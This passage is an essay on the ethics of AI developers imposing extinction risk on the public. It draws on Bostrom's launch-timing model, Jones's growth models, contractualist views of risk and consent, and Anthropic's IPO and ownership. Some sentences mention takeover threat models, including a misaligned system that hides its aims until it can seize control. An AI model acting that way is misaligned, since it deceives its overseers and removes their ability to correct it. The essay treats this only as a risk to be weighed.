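| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 50% | 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |

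A long wait makes the most sense when the risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. Waiting is pointless if the risk hardly falls, and a long wait is unnecessary if the risk falls very quickly.

Discounting greatly lowers the highest risk at which launching is better than never launching. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life count for about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years we already expect count for about 18. That threshold therefore falls from 97% to about 44%, which is why, in the model, never launching is better than launching when the risk is 50% and never falls.

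Bostrom's standard setting for risk aversion is mild. He says that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, but someone with the risk aversion in the table would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the value of their remaining life. Anyone who would refuse that gamble at 20% is considerably more risk-averse than this setting.

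All of these waits also depend on the assumption that 2.5% of people die each year. If we use a death rate of 0.76% in his formula instead, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from eight months to about eleven years. (The true figure would be a bit lower, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older.) For a 10% risk that falls at the same speed, the best wait grows from nothing to almost five years.

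Launching later than the best date also reduces life expectancy relatively little. One LessWrong commenter reran the model for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, keeping the 1-in-40 death rate, and found that waiting 11 years instead of eight months would reduce life expectancy by a tenth, from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. Someone who cared even slightly about anything other than their own lifespan, such as whether humanity has a future, would probably prefer the longer wait.

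In many of Bostrom's more detailed models, it is best to hurry to build a system that could become superintelligent, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Once the system exists, researchers can study it directly, and he expects safety to improve very quickly for a year or so before progress slows down. The advice to hurry depends on the guess that safety researchers will learn most at this late stage, and on the developer still being able to stop once it gets there.

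Better medicine could also change the baseline. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years if we became confident that other research would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Some commenters complained that he never estimates how likely this is. Others asked why he ignores cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but noted that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He also thinks less powerful AI might speed up longevity research, which he counts as another reason to pause late instead of early.

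Other dangers are a reason against waiting for safer AI, because waiting leaves us exposed to them for longer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save us from another danger. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström warns against applying a figure like this to each new model separately, since the risks add up.

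### What economic growth can justify

Bostrom's argument is about length of life, but developers also promise to make people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk the extra wealth would be worth. He imagines AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a small chance each year of ending the world. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the gains.

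In his model, we should keep the AI running for as long as

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and that average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so the left side is about 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, the right side is 10, and it makes sense to start. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is 5, and we should never switch the AI on. The cut-off is a yearly risk of about 1.7%.

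How long we should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. Then we should run the AI for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times richer and would have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. This case corresponds to a value of 1 on a standard measure of risk aversion, and at higher values extra money loses its value faster. At 2, we should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. At 3, we should stop after about two and a half years, when the total risk is 2%.

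Jones finds that even unlimited wealth would add little to well-being in the more cautious cases. With risk aversion of 2, he estimates an average American's well-being at 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. A single gamble on infinite wealth would therefore be worth taking only if the chance of death were below one in seven. People in poor countries have much more to gain from growth, so they might reasonably accept more risk.

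Longer life is the exception because, as Jones points out, years gained from medicine are in the same units as years lost to extinction. They do not lose value the way money does, so they can make large risks worth bearing. This makes Bostrom's case stronger than one based on growth. It also means that a developer should not use the promise of 1,400 years of life to justify a product that mostly saves people time at work.

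Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. In most scenarios he considers, this would justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if we give no weight to future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a model in which a social planner would give up a substantial share of everyone's consumption to remove an extinction risk that seems almost negligible. In that model, faster growth makes people more willing to pay for safety because they have more to lose.

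These results concern the value of removing the risk, so they don't show whether to launch if we can't remove it. But they make it harder for a developer to justify a risk by its benefits when the developer could have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model in the first of Jones's papers to let society pause and work on safety. After he corrected a coding error in 2025, pausing was optimal in his model in some cases.

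### Is a longer expected life enough?

Suppose Bostrom is right that launching soon would give people longer lives on average. Someone who holds the ex ante view may think this is enough to justify the risk. Frick would tell each of us, as he would tell Ann about her vaccine, that the choice was the best one for us given what was known. Nobody could complain of having been sacrificed for others, because everyone would live or die together.

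But the ex ante Pareto principle requires more than Bostrom's model shows. Launching now would have to give each person better prospects than any alternative, including a safer launch in three years. The 40-year figure is also an average, and Bostrom accepts that the old and the ill have much more reason to hurry than the young and healthy.

The principle also depends on what makes someone's prospects better. If we count only years, a person with 40 years left should accept a 90% chance of dying tonight in return for a 10% chance of living another 1,400 years, since that gives an average of 140. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks most people would be appalled by such offers. He says an ordinary person asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000 would not answer 95%, 20%, or even 1%, but would find the question absurd.

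He has no survey to support this, and people's first reaction to a strange question isn't always a good guide to what they have reason to want. Scanlon's test is about reasons, so a developer could argue that people who refuse are making a mistake. Häggström anticipates this reply and calls it paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects taking a 95% chance of killing everyone to offer people very long lives.

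People care about things that a count of years of life leaves out. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit mentioned that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He thought AI might help people understand the world, much of which is already a mystery to them. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, which he had not done.

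The reply about parents and children is partly right, but concern for your family counts more heavily against a risky launch than against waiting. If we wait, you may lose your parents but still have your children, who may then live for centuries, whereas you would lose all of them at once if a launch went wrong.

Other critics asked why Bostrom chose this question. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, said that an analysis limited to the interests of people now alive is about as useful as one written for a sociopath. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse this perspective as the whole truth, and that ethics may be so complicated that we have to study it one part at a time. Häggström objects that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first and what he postpones to a future that may never come. The criticism has some force, because the paper's opening lines state the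 comparison with surgery as a plain fact about superintelligence. But it does not show that the argument is wrong, and people now alive are the ones to whom a developer owes a justification today.

### The people who would die while we waited

If superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, each year of delay might lead to about 62 million deaths. The people who would die have as serious a complaint about the delay as anyone could have about being killed by AI.

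Strict pairwise comparison favours people who would die during a delay, just as it favoured the single patient whom a release would save. If a launch now carries a 10% risk, it gives a terminally ill woman who would otherwise die this year a 90% chance of survival. If waiting a year would reduce the risk to 8%, launching now raises a healthy person's risk by only two percentage points.

But there are far more healthy people than dying ones. Launching now would save about 56 million of the 62 million on average, because it has a 10% chance of killing them too. The extra two percentage points of risk, spread across 8.2 billion people, would cause about 164 million deaths on average. If we may add up complaints that are serious enough, as Scanlon now allows in rescue cases, the people exposed to the extra risk have the stronger case. The two sides balance if waiting reduces the risk by about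 0.7 percentage points, which gives the earlier figure of 9.3%.

This also assumes, as Bostrom's model does, that the cures arrive on the day of the launch. But he notes elsewhere that treatments discovered with less advanced AI would need clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. If cures took five years to reach most people even with superintelligence, the woman with a terminal illness would die whether or not we waited. A year's delay would instead harm people who, without the cures, would die between five and six years from now.

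The delay would harm roughly as many people, so it would do just as much harm overall. But the people who can object to it would be different, because hardly anyone knows today that they will die in exactly that year. On the ex ante view, the average person's complaint about waiting would rest only on a less than 1% chance of being harmed by it, while their complaint about an early launch would rest on an extra 2% chance of death. For most people, the complaint about launching early would then be stronger. It would still be weaker for the very old, who have a much higher chance of dying in any given year.

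### Killing people and failing to save them

A calculation of life expectancy counts a death from AI the same as a death from cancer, but most people think killing someone is much harder to justify than failing to save them. A developer who launches a system that kills everyone has killed them, while one who waits has failed to save people who die of illness. In a well-known example, a surgeon has five patients who each need an organ to survive. She may not kill a healthy visitor and give them his organs, even though five people would live and only one would die.

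A LessWrong commenter used a similar idea against Bostrom, describing a plan that would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. This gives the same life expectancy as a 97% chance of killing everyone, and nearly everybody would think it monstrous. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to distinguish between setting out to kill people and "allowing technological progress to continue". He added that the plan would leave some far better off than others, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

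His distinction is fair for a government deciding whether to ban superintelligence, because the government would be allowing other people to take a risk. It doesn't help the company that builds the system, which would be creating the risk itself.

Even so, an act such as vaccinating children can be right although it causes some deaths. Unlike the visitor in the surgeon's hospital, who had nothing to gain, most people exposed to superintelligence could gain a great deal from it. That makes the risk easier to justify to them than if they were being used for the sake of others.

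We can roughly estimate how much the distinction between killing and failing to save matters by giving more weight to the years a developer takes from people than to the years it gives them. Compared with never launching, someone whom AI kills loses about 40 years, and someone who survives a successful launch gains 1,360. If we count each lost year ten times, as an illustration, Bostrom's threshold falls from 97% to 77%. If a successful launch would add only 20 years, the same weighting lowers the threshold from 33% to just under 5%. So a developer can largely ignore the distinction if it expects superintelligence to make people live for centuries and the alternative is never building it, but not if it expects more ordinary medical progress.

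The distinction also makes waiting easier to justify. If we count a death from AI as only twice as bad as a death that AI could have prevented, waiting a year is worthwhile if the risk falls from 10% to below about 9.7%. The threshold would be about 9.3% if we counted both deaths equally.

### The patient and the surgeon

In Bostrom's analogy, the patient weighs the risks and decides. But a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if she is right that the operation would add ten years to his life. She may operate without asking if a patient is unconscious and will die before he wakes up, because she has to guess what he would want. Most of the people exposed to the risk from AI are conscious and could be asked, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

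Kulveit complained that the analogy lets a utilitarian planner decide when the surgery happens and gives the patient no say. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the risks and benefits for him beforehand is useful whoever ought to decide. This is a good defence of the paper, since a doctor who explains the odds does nothing wrong. But it also means that the paper cannot justify a launch by itself, just as survival statistics cannot justify operating on someone who hasn't agreed.

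Häggström instead compares the situation to a taxi ride. You are with two members of your family when a bridge starts to open ahead of you. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström admits that the benefits of AI are much greater than saving five minutes, but many more lives are also at stake, and the taxi driver at least asks his passengers. In his reply to Bostrom, he accepts that giving everyone on Earth a veto would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority. A risk can offer people good prospects without their having agreed to it, and whether justifying it requires their actual agreement is a further question.

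The heart patient also has only months to live, so waiting a year for a better surgeon would probably kill him. The average person has less than a 1% chance of dying in that year. A closer comparison would be a 35-year-old with a disease that will kill him in middle or old age, whose surgeon has never performed the operation and is still learning how. His doctors would probably advise him to wait a few years.

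Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about AI. He thinks it has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that its medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk of any company building superintelligence. He thinks the only reasonable defence for building it is that someone else might do so anyway. In his view, this probably holds even for entirely selfish people, because they would do better to delay superintelligence by at least a few years while researchers learn how to make it safer.

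Carlsmith gives no figures for this, but we can check it with the actual death rate. If launching today carries a 10% risk, waiting three years would improve the average person's chances as long as the risk fell below about 7.9%. For a five-year wait, it would have to fall below about 6.5%. Nobody knows how fast safety research will reduce the risk, so a selfish person can't be certain that Carlsmith is right. But leaving aside what its competitors might do, a developer that puts the risk at 10% and refuses to wait three years has to believe that research in that time would cut the risk by less than about a fifth.

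## Does it matter that some gain much more than others?

Bostrom's 97% threshold uses an average life expectancy, and an average can rise while some people's prospects get worse. If a launch worsens even one group's prospects, the ex ante Pareto principle no longer supports it, and the developer has to justify the loss to that group by appealing to other people's gains.

Ruth, Leo and Chisomo are three invented people. Ruth is 80 and ill, with two years to live. Leo is a healthy 20-year-old who can expect another 60 years. Chisomo is a farmer in Malawi who can expect another 40, and she will never get any treatment that AI discovers. Launching superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of killing all three, and ten years of safety work would cut the risk to 5%. As in Bostrom's model, anyone who gets the treatments lives another 1,400 years on average. The table gives the years each person can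 expect.

| | Never launch | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 1,260 | 2 |
| Leo | 60 | 1,260 | 1,340 |
| Chisomo | 40 | 36 | 38.5 |
| Average | 34 | 852 | 460 |

The average is highest if the developer launches now, but only Ruth should want that. Leo would do better if the developer waited, and Chisomo would do best if nobody ever launched. Their interests differ even though a launch would expose them all to the same risk.

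Chisomo's complaint doesn't by itself make the launch wrong. She loses four years if the developer launches, while Ruth loses 1,258 if nobody does, so strict pairwise comparison still favours launching. But the developer can no longer compare Chisomo to a heart patient who has surgery for his own good, because she is taking the risk for Ruth and Leo.

Her complaint is much stronger if the developer could also get the treatments to her. She could then expect 1,260 years of life, like the others, so she loses 1,224 expected years if the developer launches without providing them to her.

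### Why the worst off might want to hurry

Bostrom thinks that the poor and the miserable should prefer an early launch of superintelligence, as should the old and the sick, because they have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds. He argues that prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the badly off, should therefore want superintelligence sooner than people who weight everyone's benefits equally. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, and the difference in age only partly offsets this.

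The argument depends on who counts as badly off. If we count the years people have left, Ruth is far worse off than Leo, which favours an early launch, but the difference is much smaller if we count their whole lives. Bostrom thinks that in rich countries, people who are now about 80 have the shortest expected lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer. That would also favour an early launch, though he isn't sure this pattern holds in poor countries, where many people die in infancy.

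The view he calls "full cup" implies the opposite. On this view, dying before about seventy is bad, but living much longer adds little, just as you can't pour more into a full cup. If we count only the years before seventy, launching now gives Ruth nothing and reduces Leo's expected years from fifty to forty-five. Superintelligence might still make life better, but the extra centuries would hardly count, and the best launch date would be much later.

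Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that years after seventy seem to matter less only because old age now brings pain, loneliness and decline, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, old people value their lives highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

This is good evidence that Ruth would benefit from living longer, but it doesn't show whose claim is stronger when she and Leo want different things. Suppose a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old will both die this week, and we have one dose of a drug that would give either of them twenty good years. Many people would give it to the 30-year-old, who has had much less life. Bostrom discusses a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment, and finds it plausible that their claims are equal. But neither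 has had a full life, so the case doesn't test the full cup view.

About 7 million of the roughly 3.3 billion people under 25 die each year. To someone who cared only about preventing those deaths, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points when people of all ages are counted. Someone who gives priority to people who would die young should therefore accept a delay for a much smaller gain in safety.

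### Would the benefits reach the poor?

Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of a country that leads in AI might benefit more than other people, but he leaves this outside the scope of his paper. His claim that the poor should want an early launch depends on how the benefits are distributed, because they gain only if the treatments and wealth reach them.

If the alternative is never launching, they need only a small chance of receiving the treatments for launching to raise their life expectancy. If Chisomo had a 1% chance, launching would raise hers as long as the risk of extinction was below about 25%. With a one-in-a-thousand chance, the limit would be about 3%. These limits are so high only because the calculation gives full weight to 1,400 years of life. Someone who would refuse to gamble their life on a small chance of living for centuries therefore has no reason to accept them.

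A long wait for treatment is a bigger problem for the argument that the poor should want to hurry. Effective combination therapy for HIV reached rich countries in 1996. At the end of 2003, only about 100,000 of the several million people who needed it in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving it. Prices then fell, donors paid for much of the treatment, and most Africans with HIV now receive it. Someone with 40 years left could survive a wait that long, but a poor woman of Ruth's age probably couldn't. People who are both old and poor may be the least likely to live until the treatments reach them, even though they seem to have the most to gain from an early launch.

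Superintelligence might shorten the wait by making treatments very cheap. Inventors also tend to keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that US innovators had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers. But if AI takes over most paid work, people who live on their wages will have less money to spend. Whether they benefited would then depend largely on governments and on the owners of AI companies.

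### Who owns the gains

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The price of $83 per share valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

| Holder | Part of the company | Approximate value at $97 a share |
|---|---|---|
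| Amazon | 14.7% | $250 billion |
| Google | 13.7% | $230 billion |
| The seven co-founders together | Just under 10% | $163 billion |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About 5% | $82 billion |

Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon could raise its stake to 23.8% by converting notes it holds into shares, at about $2.09 or $5.05 each. Each co-founder has about 240 million shares, worth roughly $23 billion at the first day's closing price, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The co-founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each of them with nearly $5 billion.

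Smaller investors can also share in the gains. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on sale for them, and in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that many Americans may also come to own some through index funds in their pension accounts. This spreads the gains among people who have savings, but someone like Chisomo probably has none to invest.

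Public shareholders have almost no control over Anthropic. A single share, held by a company the co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests with its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Those people include everyone exposed to the risk. But under Delaware law, which governs the company, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and only if they own enough shares.

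The Public Benefit Fund is Anthropic's most concrete scheme for sharing its gains. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to the fund if shareholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% the company's value rises above a baseline. The fund might give money to charities or directly to particular groups of people, and Anthropic says it might help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic owns the fund outright. A week after the announcement, nobody had decided who would receive the money or how to govern the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

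$82 billion is enormous for a charity, but it is only $10 for each person exposed to the risk. If Anthropic became ten times as valuable, and the board added 2% each time its value grew by half, the fund would own 15% of the company, worth about $300 per person.

### An equitable system of risks

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, and asks what can override it. In one of his examples, a polluting factory passes a standard risk analysis because its benefits to Sweden as a whole outweigh the harm to its neighbours, but the neighbours bear all of the health risk and receive little of the money. Requiring every risky activity to benefit each person it puts at risk would protect the neighbours, but it would also forbid driving, since you don't benefit when a stranger drives through your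 town.

Hansson therefore allows mutual risks. Other people may endanger you by driving because you may endanger them in the same way, and everyone gains. He also allows people to trade different risks. You might live near a factory that makes something only I use, while I live near one that makes something only you use.

A system of risk-taking can leave everyone slightly better off and still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society, while the upper class lives in comfort and safety. He thinks people exposed to risk are entitled to a fair share of the advantages, so his final rule allows exposing someone to a risk only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

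The risk from AI is mutual in the sense that extinction would kill Anthropic's founders as well as Chisomo, which gives the founders a strong reason to be careful. But Chisomo doesn't expose them to any comparable risk, and unlike drivers, who get something in return for the danger they face, she gains nothing from being free to start an AI company of her own.

A developer could reply that AI is part of a larger exchange. Chisomo has benefited from vaccines and mobile phones, and other people bore some of the risks of developing them. But this reply would justify almost any risk. Modern medicine has added decades to the average life, so even a large new risk would leave her better off than if modern technology had never existed. She would still have vaccines if nobody built superintelligence, so we should ask what superintelligence itself would add to her prospects. Hansson calls his rule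 preliminary and does not explain where one system of risk-taking ends and another begins, or how equal the shares must be.

### Is inequality an objection in itself?

Suppose a launch would add one year to Chisomo's life expectancy and 1,200 years to Leo's. Chisomo would be better off than if nobody launched, but could she still object?

She can't object just because Leo gets more, since both of them would lose years of life if the developer cancelled the launch. But if the developer could have given her much more while leaving others only modestly worse off, she has a strong complaint, because she can compare the launch with a fairer one. The developer would have to explain why it kept the benefits from her, and protecting its profits would be a poor reason. Unequal benefits therefore matter mainly because they weaken the developer's justification for the risk.

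Unfairness can also be a complaint in its own right. Rahul Kumar, whom Endörfer discusses in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, points out that people can reject a principle for what it permits as well as for its effects on them. For example, it might permit conduct that is discriminatory or unfair, or that threatens their autonomy. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five chambers of a six-chambered gun, fires it once at another person's legs and pays full compensation for any injury. Shooting at the person was still wrong, even though the payment makes up for the injury.

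A company that risked Chisomo's life for its customers and shareholders, when it could easily have included her in the benefits, would also wrong her. This complaint is hard to weigh against years of life. It seems too weak to justify denying cures to everyone else if there is no way to share them with her, but strong enough to rule out an unfair launch when a fair one is possible.

Inequality could cause further harm. If a few people owned superintelligence and everyone else depended on them, the owners might be able to take power permanently.

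### Paying for the risk

A developer might try to make the risk fairer by compensating people for it. Contractualists disagree about when it should pay.

Endörfer returns to Jeb, the Amish farmer who lives under a flight path. In this version, Jeb loses an arm to falling debris, and $500,000 would fully compensate him. Everyone under the flight path has a one-in-a-million chance of the same injury. We could pay $500,000 to each person who is injured, or pay everyone 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. The two schemes have the same expected value, so on the ex ante view a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer either, and should prefer $1 in advance to both. But telling Jeb after the accident that he has already had his dollar would be callous, and Endörfer thinks the ex ante view can't explain why.

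One reply is that most people are risk-averse and would prefer to be insured. Endörfer answers that they would still give up the insurance for a large enough payment in advance, such as $10,000. Another reply is that we have a general duty to help injured people. If that duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. If it covers the full $500,000, the ex post view can permit air travel too, so the ex ante view loses one of its main advantages. Frick's decomposition test may be a better answer, because refusing to help Jeb after the accident is a separate decision that we would have to justify to him then.

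The ex post view explains compensation more easily. Jeb has the strongest complaint against air travel, and fully compensating him removes it. But no payment can make up for a death. Endörfer concludes that if an activity is almost certain to kill someone, we should forbid it unless forbidding it would cause more harms of comparable seriousness. So a developer can't use compensation to justify selling a product that will kill a few people and only save others some time. This rule doesn't forbid a 5% chance of extinction, because it isn't almost certain that anyone will die.

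Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, and after a smaller catastrophe there wouldn't be enough money to compensate the survivors. If AI killed one person in a thousand, about 8 million people would die. At $9 million per life, the damages would be about $74 trillion, nearly fifty times what Anthropic was worth when it sold its shares. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so as shareholders they would lose no more in a worse disaster than in one just large enough to wipe out the company.

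Liability could still encourage developers to be careful if courts accounted for how much worse an accident might have been. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for this purpose. If an accident did $1 billion of damage but carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of the $74 trillion disaster, the developer would owe about $75 billion. This would work only if smaller accidents came first, and a misaligned system that concealed its aims until it could take control might not cause any.

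To compensate people for a risk of extinction, a developer would have to pay them in advance. At $9 million per statistical life, compensation for a 1% risk of death would be $90,000 per person. Paying everyone on Earth that much would cost about $740 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. The $10 per person in Anthropic's fund would compensate for a risk of about one in 900,000. A developer could reduce the total by paying poor people less, since they usually accept less money for taking a risk, but that would take advantage of their poverty.

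Guaranteeing access to the treatments would help Chisomo more than cash. Suppose the developer made a binding promise, enforceable by people outside the company, to provide them free to everyone. If the promise were certain to be kept, her life expectancy under an immediate launch would rise from 36 years to 1,260. The promise would be worthless if the launch killed her, but it would give her a share of the benefits in return for the risk. But Leo would still be better off waiting, and the developer would have set the terms without asking any of them.

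## Do the people exposed have to agree?

Leo might refuse a 10% risk of death on any terms, while Ruth might beg the developer to hurry, but nobody has asked either of them. People can object to not being asked even when the terms are good, just as a patient can object to an operation done without his consent even if it would help him. Whether this objection makes it wrong to impose the risk depends partly on what agreement could mean when eight billion people share a single risk.

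### Four ways to agree

To give actual consent, a person has to understand what they are agreeing to, be free to refuse, and say yes. For frontier AI, everyone alive would have to consent, including more than two billion children, most of whom are too young to do so. If each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance of everyone agreeing would be about 1 in 3,000.

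People consent tacitly when their conduct shows that they agree. John Locke thought that anyone who so much as travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its government. David Hume replied that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not accept the captain's authority by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Nobody can leave the planet to avoid the risk from AI either. People who use a chatbot have agreed at most to the terms of that product. Developers can't treat use as approval, since Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

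Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were informed and reasonable. It requires no actual agreement, so even a risk to eight billion people could pass this test. But Ronald Dworkin pointed out that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A developer that claims people would agree if they understood is claiming that there are good reasons to agree, and it still has to give those reasons. Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection requires reasons of this kind.

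A legitimate government can also authorise a risk on its people's behalf. A parliament can approve an airport, for example, even if the nearest villagers oppose it. Not everyone has to agree, but the government has to know the relevant facts, actually make a decision and represent the people exposed, and no government represents all eight billion people exposed to catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

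### The argument from consent

The simplest argument against the developers uses actual consent:

1. Building frontier AI exposes everyone to a serious chance of death or lasting loss of control.
2. It is wrong to expose people to a serious chance of such harm without their actual consent.
3. Most of the people exposed have not consented.
4. So building frontier AI is wrong.

Most people have clearly not consented to the risk. Some experts would deny that the danger is serious, but several developers cannot credibly do so. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have all mentioned estimates of around 10% to 25% in interviews. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether imposing such a risk requires the consent of the people exposed.

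Without the word "serious", that rule would forbid driving past Bob and flying over Jeb. We could call a risk serious if it exceeds the British regulator's limit of one in 10,000 a year. Drivers in the United States kill about 7,000 pedestrians a year, or one American in 48,000, so they would not need everyone's permission. Most published estimates of AI risk are well above the limit. So someone who makes this argument can allow ordinary traffic and still object to AI.

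Nuclear weapons are a harder case. John F. Kennedy is said to have put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 between one in three and even. Hardly any of the people such a war would have killed had agreed to that risk. Anyone who thinks nuclear deterrence was justified must either reject the rule that the people exposed have to agree, or make an exception for risks that governments take to prevent something worse. Others will conclude that deterrence was wrong too.

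The rule also gives every person a veto. Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone unless we launch a rocket that has a 1% chance of exploding and killing everyone. If one person refuses to consent to the launch, hardly anybody would think we must let the asteroid hit. If we add an exception for unreasonable refusals, consent is no longer a strict requirement, and we have to ask again what people have reason to refuse.

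These cases are consistent with a weaker rule, under which a developer that has not asked the people exposed needs a stronger justification than one that has. Scanlon argues that people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices, so taking a choice away from them is itself a burden. Other considerations can outweigh that burden, as they do in the case of the hermit, but it is greater when the danger is large and nobody can avoid it.

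### Patients, research subjects and bystanders

Medical researchers work under a stricter rule. In 1947, the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg declared that the voluntary consent of the human subject is "absolutely essential". Researchers today must explain what they will do and what could go wrong, and subjects can leave a study at any time.

Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, applies the idea of informed consent to AI. He notes that a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car has not signed a form as its buyer has. Green admits that sending a detailed consent form to everyone in the United States would be "incredibly impractical", and wants a public conversation about AI instead, with elected officials looking after the public's interests. He writes that society "certainly does not consent" to runaway AI. Although he calls his proposal informed consent,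 it would replace each person's agreement with authorisation by a government.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further, arguing that people could not give informed consent to superintelligence even if developers asked, because nobody can explain or predict what it would do. This seems too strong. In the first human trial of a drug, neither the volunteers nor the researchers know what it will do, but the volunteers can still consent to that uncertainty if someone describes it honestly.

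The right to withdraw is a bigger difficulty. Drug researchers begin with a few volunteers and small doses, and a volunteer who changes her mind can leave the trial. An AI developer can also test a model on volunteers first, but it can't confine the risk of extinction to them, and nobody could withdraw after a launch went wrong.

Medicine makes some exceptions to the requirement for consent. Since 1996, US regulators have let researchers test emergency treatments on patients who cannot consent, for example because their hearts have stopped. The patients must have a life-threatening condition for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and they must themselves stand to benefit. The researchers must also consult the communities where the trial will take place and publish their plans beforehand. This exception offers little support to an AI developer that can't get consent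 from eight billion people, because most of the people it endangers are conscious. Even under the exception, the developer would have to consult the public before going ahead.

Doctors need consent even for a blood test that carries almost no risk, because they are touching someone's body. An AI developer doesn't touch anyone, so this rule doesn't apply. The medical rules are more useful as a guide to what a developer should tell people before it can claim that they agreed.

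### What people say when someone asks

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI far more often than they have asked Malawians. In a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago, most US adults said AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026). Ortutay and Sanders (2026) add that about eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly, in response to a similar question that also let people answer "not sure". Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked adults nationwide directly about human survival in a survey published on 30 September.

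| Poll | People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
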